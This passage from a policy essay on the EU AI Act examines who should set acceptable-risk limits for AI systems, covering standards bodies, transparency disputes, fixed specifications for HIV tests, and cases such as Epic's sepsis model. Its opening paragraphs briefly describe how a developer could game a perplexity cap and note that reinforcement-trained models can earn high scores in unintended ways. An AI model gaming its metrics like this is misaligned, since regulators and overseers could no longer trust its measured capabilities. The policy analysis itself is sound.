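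Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. For example, a developer could train its model to predict the test text slightly worse, then recover the lost ability through reinforcement learning. Even honest developers would have a reason to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model rewarded for high scores can learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend.

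The evidence suggests that a limit on perplexity would slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to them, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into later training.

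Kaplan's objection is strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki's proposal includes other measurements. Developers could cap both loss and tested capabilities, so that improving a model through reinforcement learning would not evade both limits. They would again face the measurement problems of capability thresholds, but a model would escape the limits only if both measures missed it.

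Under the Code of Practice, perplexity could hardly replace the tiers for the four specified risks, because a loss of 0.70 does not show whether a novice could grow a pathogen with the model's help. But signatories also have to define "trigger points" for running lighter tests during a model's life. The Code's examples include time and training compute, and perplexity would also work well. A developer could test for biological and cyber capabilities each time the loss fell by 0.02, which at the recent rate would be about every six or seven weeks.

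## Who should decide the limits

The emergency-call company chose its own limit of 80% sensitivity, and the large AI developers also choose their own risk tiers. In both cases, a company judges a risk that other people bear. A standards committee or a public authority could set the limit instead, and each of the three options has supporters.

### Three candidates

The provider knows the system best. The emergency-call company, for example, has the recordings, knows that its tool struggles with accented speech, and can revise a limit within weeks when it learns more about patient survival. The Act's preamble also gives a practical reason for letting most providers assess themselves, at least at first, which is that professional certifiers' experience is in product safety and many AI risks are of a different kind.

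A standards body can pool the knowledge of competing companies, academics and consumer groups. A shared method also lets an ambulance service compare two tools. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It added that turning legal requirements into specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications.

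Others consider acceptable harm a political question, and think people who may die because of a limit should at least be able to vote out whoever set it. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants standards to remain "a technical tool that follows political decisions", according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. The European Disability Forum would go further. Its deputy director told a hearing of an EU advisory committee that an accountable body should write the standards the Commission requests (EESC, 2026). One proposed model was the US Access Board, a federal agency that writes accessibility standards.

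### What each can do under the Act

Self-assessment currently covers every use in Annex III except biometrics. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can refuse a certificate. It can also see the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. Outside assessment makes the judgement more independent, but the assessor has no more numerical limits to apply than the provider does. A notified body that thought 80% too low for a system would have to base its objection on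 the same word, "appropriate".

The Commission can settle such an argument in advance by adopting common specifications. Article 41 allows this if the standards are late, depart from the Commission's request or "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". Representatives of the member states then vote on the text. The Commission arguably has grounds already, because all but one of the planned standards are unfinished. But in February it was not planning any common specifications and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. It will reconsider if the finished standards fall short.

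Having a public body write common specifications would not necessarily involve the public more, since a committee of officials could consult fewer patients than a standards body does. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* recommends them only for well-defined exceptional cases and calls for clearer safeguards to make the Commission's drafting transparent and inclusive.

Market surveillance authorities usually act after release. They can demand the file and the data, and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, normally within 15 working days. Under Article 82, they can also require changes to a system that complies with the Act but endangers people. An authority could therefore act against the emergency-call tool without first proving that the 80% limit was unlawful.

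When setting a fine, the authority considers how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the provider was negligent. Misleading an authority or a notified body is a separate breach, with fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. This gives the provider a reason to report an embarrassing test result honestly. Enforcement depends on officials who can check compliance, and member states have been slow to appoint them.

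### Value judgements in a technical committee

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, explains in an analysis of the draft Act that the EU's product-safety system assumes EU institutions make the political decisions and standards bodies make "purely technical" ones. The two are hard to separate, even when a choice looks purely statistical. For example, if a committee requires tests at 90% confidence instead of 95%, the chance that a tool exactly at the limit passes by luck doubles from 5% to 10%. Providers can then run a smaller and cheaper test, but patients bear the extra risk.

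Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects to leaving such choices to a private body, especially where they concern fundamental rights. By its count, civil society made up only 9% of the members of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards (Euronews, 2025). The European Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

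Both figures could be right, because the larger one includes several groups besides civil society. The count depends heavily on how the "independents" are classified, since a consultant may work for a technology company. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the results are on a platform that requires a login and the committee's list of members omits their employers. Even a reliable count would not measure influence, because someone whose employer pays for two days a week on standards can do far more than a volunteer who attends once a month.

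The standards bodies and the Commission can point to some real counterweights. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small companies, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The trade union confederation ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness, and ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU also funds some of this work, with grants for standards of all kinds averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 to ETUC.

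Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules on balance and openness like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The European Commission replies that such rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a good argument against banning people with conflicts of interest but a weak one against disclosure, because the committee could publish who employs its members without excluding any of them.

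### Who may read the standards

Standards bodies earn money by selling standards, so a citizen may have to pay to read a text that helps determine what is lawful. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused. On 5 March 2024, the Court ruled in their favour. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

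The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards but considers them part of EU law only once it has cited them in the Official Journal. On that reading, anyone has been able to request EN 18286, the quality management standard, since October 2026, but the ruling does not yet cover the drafts on risk management and accuracy. This access helps a patient's lawyer after an accident more than it helps a patients' organisation that wants to change a draft.

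In a statement attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC point out that every draft standard goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. They say they have done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, including through a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. But their rules keep working documents within the organisations involved, and even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) has to refer readers to their national standards body for details of unfinished standards. By the time of the public enquiry, the committee has already made most of its choices, and readers cannot find out who argued for which choice.

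Corporate Europe Observatory raised the lack of minutes and participant lists with the European Commission before complaining to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle of standardisation and referred to the standards bodies' code of conduct. That code forbids participants to reveal other participants' identities or employers when they use what they have heard, unless that information is in the official minutes or they have consent.

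Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission argued that minutes and experts' contributions are not law and that disclosing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

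In her decision of 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more civil society organisations. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

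Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the outcome under the headline "Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI". The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to do anything, and the decision leaves the drafting with the standards bodies, so the outcome was less of a defeat for the Commission than the headline suggests.

Parliament and the member states have a stronger remedy. If they think a cited standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, they can formally object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Elected politicians can therefore challenge a bad standard, but only after its publication.

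The Commission proposed a new law on standardisation in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), it would set clearer deadlines for requested standards, clarify the use of common specifications and let other organisations contribute, with the aim of cutting the average time for a standard from six years to four. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe and lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems that prompted it. Small companies support the proposal's aims but want a stronger voice, according to SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text, so providers preparing for December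 2027 should not count on it.

### Certifying a process

Another complaint is that the standards describe how to choose a limit but not what it should be, and more openness would not answer it. The emergency-call company accepts seven preventable deaths per 1,000 arrests. Suppose a rival accepts 12. With one preventable death for every 30 missed arrests, the rival's tool could miss up to 360 arrests per 1,000, so it would need a sensitivity of only 64%. Both companies could fully comply with the draft risk management standard and affix the same CE mark.

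The ambulance service can see the difference, because each manual must state its tool's accuracy. But the patient never sees the manual, and a service with a tight budget may buy the cheaper tool. The Ada Lovelace Institute described JTC 21's standards as focused on procedure and documentation, and suggested that a benchmarking institute could add more substantive ones.

The usual reply is that no single level could suit every high-risk system. A sensitivity of 80% has a definite meaning for a system that detects cardiac arrests in emergency calls, because the ambulance crew finds out who had one. For a hiring tool, it is unclear what the 80% would refer to, because employers disagree about who is a good candidate and never learn how the people they rejected would have done. A single level would therefore either be too loose to protect anyone or, if strict enough for emergency calls, be meaningless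 elsewhere.

Under the European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", contain reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product rather than for the company's competence or resources. These criteria favour definite results. But under the same checklist, standards bodies should avoid interpreting legal requirements, and a committee that declared 80% "appropriate" would be interpreting one. Officials who reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

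Standards could at least make providers' own limits comparable. A standard for emergency-call tools could define what counts as a cardiac arrest, how quickly the tool must flag it, how to treat calls the tool never processed, and which confidence level to use. An ambulance service, a journalist or an authority could then compare the rival's 64% with the company's 80%. These definitions also involve value judgements, but smaller ones than deciding how many deaths to accept.

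### What HIV tests have that AI systems lack

The reply about hiring tools and emergency calls defeats a single level for all AI, but it does not defeat a separate level for each kind of system. European law already has such levels for some medical tests. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107 sets common specifications for the riskiest ones, including tests for HIV antibodies:

| | Infected people | Uninfected blood donors |
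|---|---|---|
| Laboratory screening test | Detects every one of at least 400 HIV-1 and 100 HIV-2 samples | Clears at least 99.5% of 5,000 or more |
| Rapid test | The same | Clears at least 99% of 1,000 or more |

The regulation fixes the sample size as well as the required result, so a manufacturer cannot pass through a lucky result on a small sample. If a test detects all 400 HIV-1 samples, its sensitivity is at least 99.3%, with 95% confidence. Rapid tests are allowed more false positives, so the required levels differ even between two products with the same purpose. A manufacturer can depart from the specifications only by justifying that its solution is at least as safe and effective. Article 41 of the AI Act sets nearly the same rule. A notified body assesses these tests, and an independent EU reference laboratory checks their performance where one has been designated.

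Emergency-call tools could follow this model reasonably well. An authority could require a minimum sensitivity within the first minute and a maximum false-flag rate, and an independent laboratory could test each tool on recordings that no provider has heard. This would be more work than testing blood, because the EU has 24 official languages and callers describe the same collapse in very different words. The authority would also need to review the limits regularly, since limits that were demanding in 2027 could soon fall far short of what the best tools achieve. The public limits would be a minimum, and providers would still have to reduce risk further wherever they could.

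Hiring tools are less suited to sector-specific levels, because there is no set of candidates known to be good in the way that a blood sample can be known to contain HIV. An authority could require providers to report selection rates by sex and age in a standard form, but it would find it much harder to set the share of good candidates a tool must find. Sector-specific levels therefore meet both objections where people agree on what a correct result is and can estimate the harm from a wrong one. A public body should set the minimum for those uses, particularly where errors kill people. The provider's judgement is hard to replace for other uses, and it matters more there that outsiders can inspect it.

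This would not be simple to achieve under the present Act. The Commission could put levels into common specifications while standards are missing, but it would probably have to withdraw any specifications covering the same requirements once adequate standards were available, even if those standards contained no levels.

### How self-set limits have turned out

No provider has to set limits under the Act's high-risk rules before December 2027, so the available evidence comes from related fields. That evidence gives some reason to distrust figures that only the seller has checked.

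Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it independently on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At the alert setting they studied, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap. This is a further argument for standard definitions, because hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before anyone published a large independent test.

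Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish the results, but the law sets no pass mark. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool, so the researchers could not tell how many were breaking it. An employer with bad results might also conclude, on legal advice, that it is safer not to publish.

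The city's enforcement did not make up for this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The AI Act gives its authorities stronger powers and sets fines high enough to matter, but it too lets providers decide that a system falls outside the rules. Providers must register that decision, so authorities can at least see which systems to check.

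Outside assessors can fail too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. According to the Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt*, TÜV Rheinland visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit and never ordered an inspection of the implants. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. The Court held that the law at the time did not generally require a notified body to examine devices or make surprise visits. EU law now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers. The case shows the risk of relying on any assessor, public or private, that reads the documents without testing the product.

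Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop systems under an authority's supervision, could provide better evidence about AI. To decide whether to trust limits that companies set themselves, a regulator needs to know which limits the participants chose and how often their systems later missed them. So far, sandboxes have mostly produced other information. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues (2020) found that companies entering the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards, but capital raised is a poor measure of customer safety. Spain selected 12 high-risk systems for a pilot of the AI Act's requirements in 2025 and used the experience to write guides that help providers prepare their documentation.

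Under Article 57 of the Act, an authority gives each participant an exit report on what it did and learned in the sandbox. Other authorities must consider the report favourably, and a company that followed the agreed plan in good faith will not be fined for breaches of the Act during the test. But the report becomes public only if both the authority and the provider agree. The annual summaries that authorities must publish could provide some of the missing information if they included each system's acceptance limit, test result and error rate a year after release, without naming the company.
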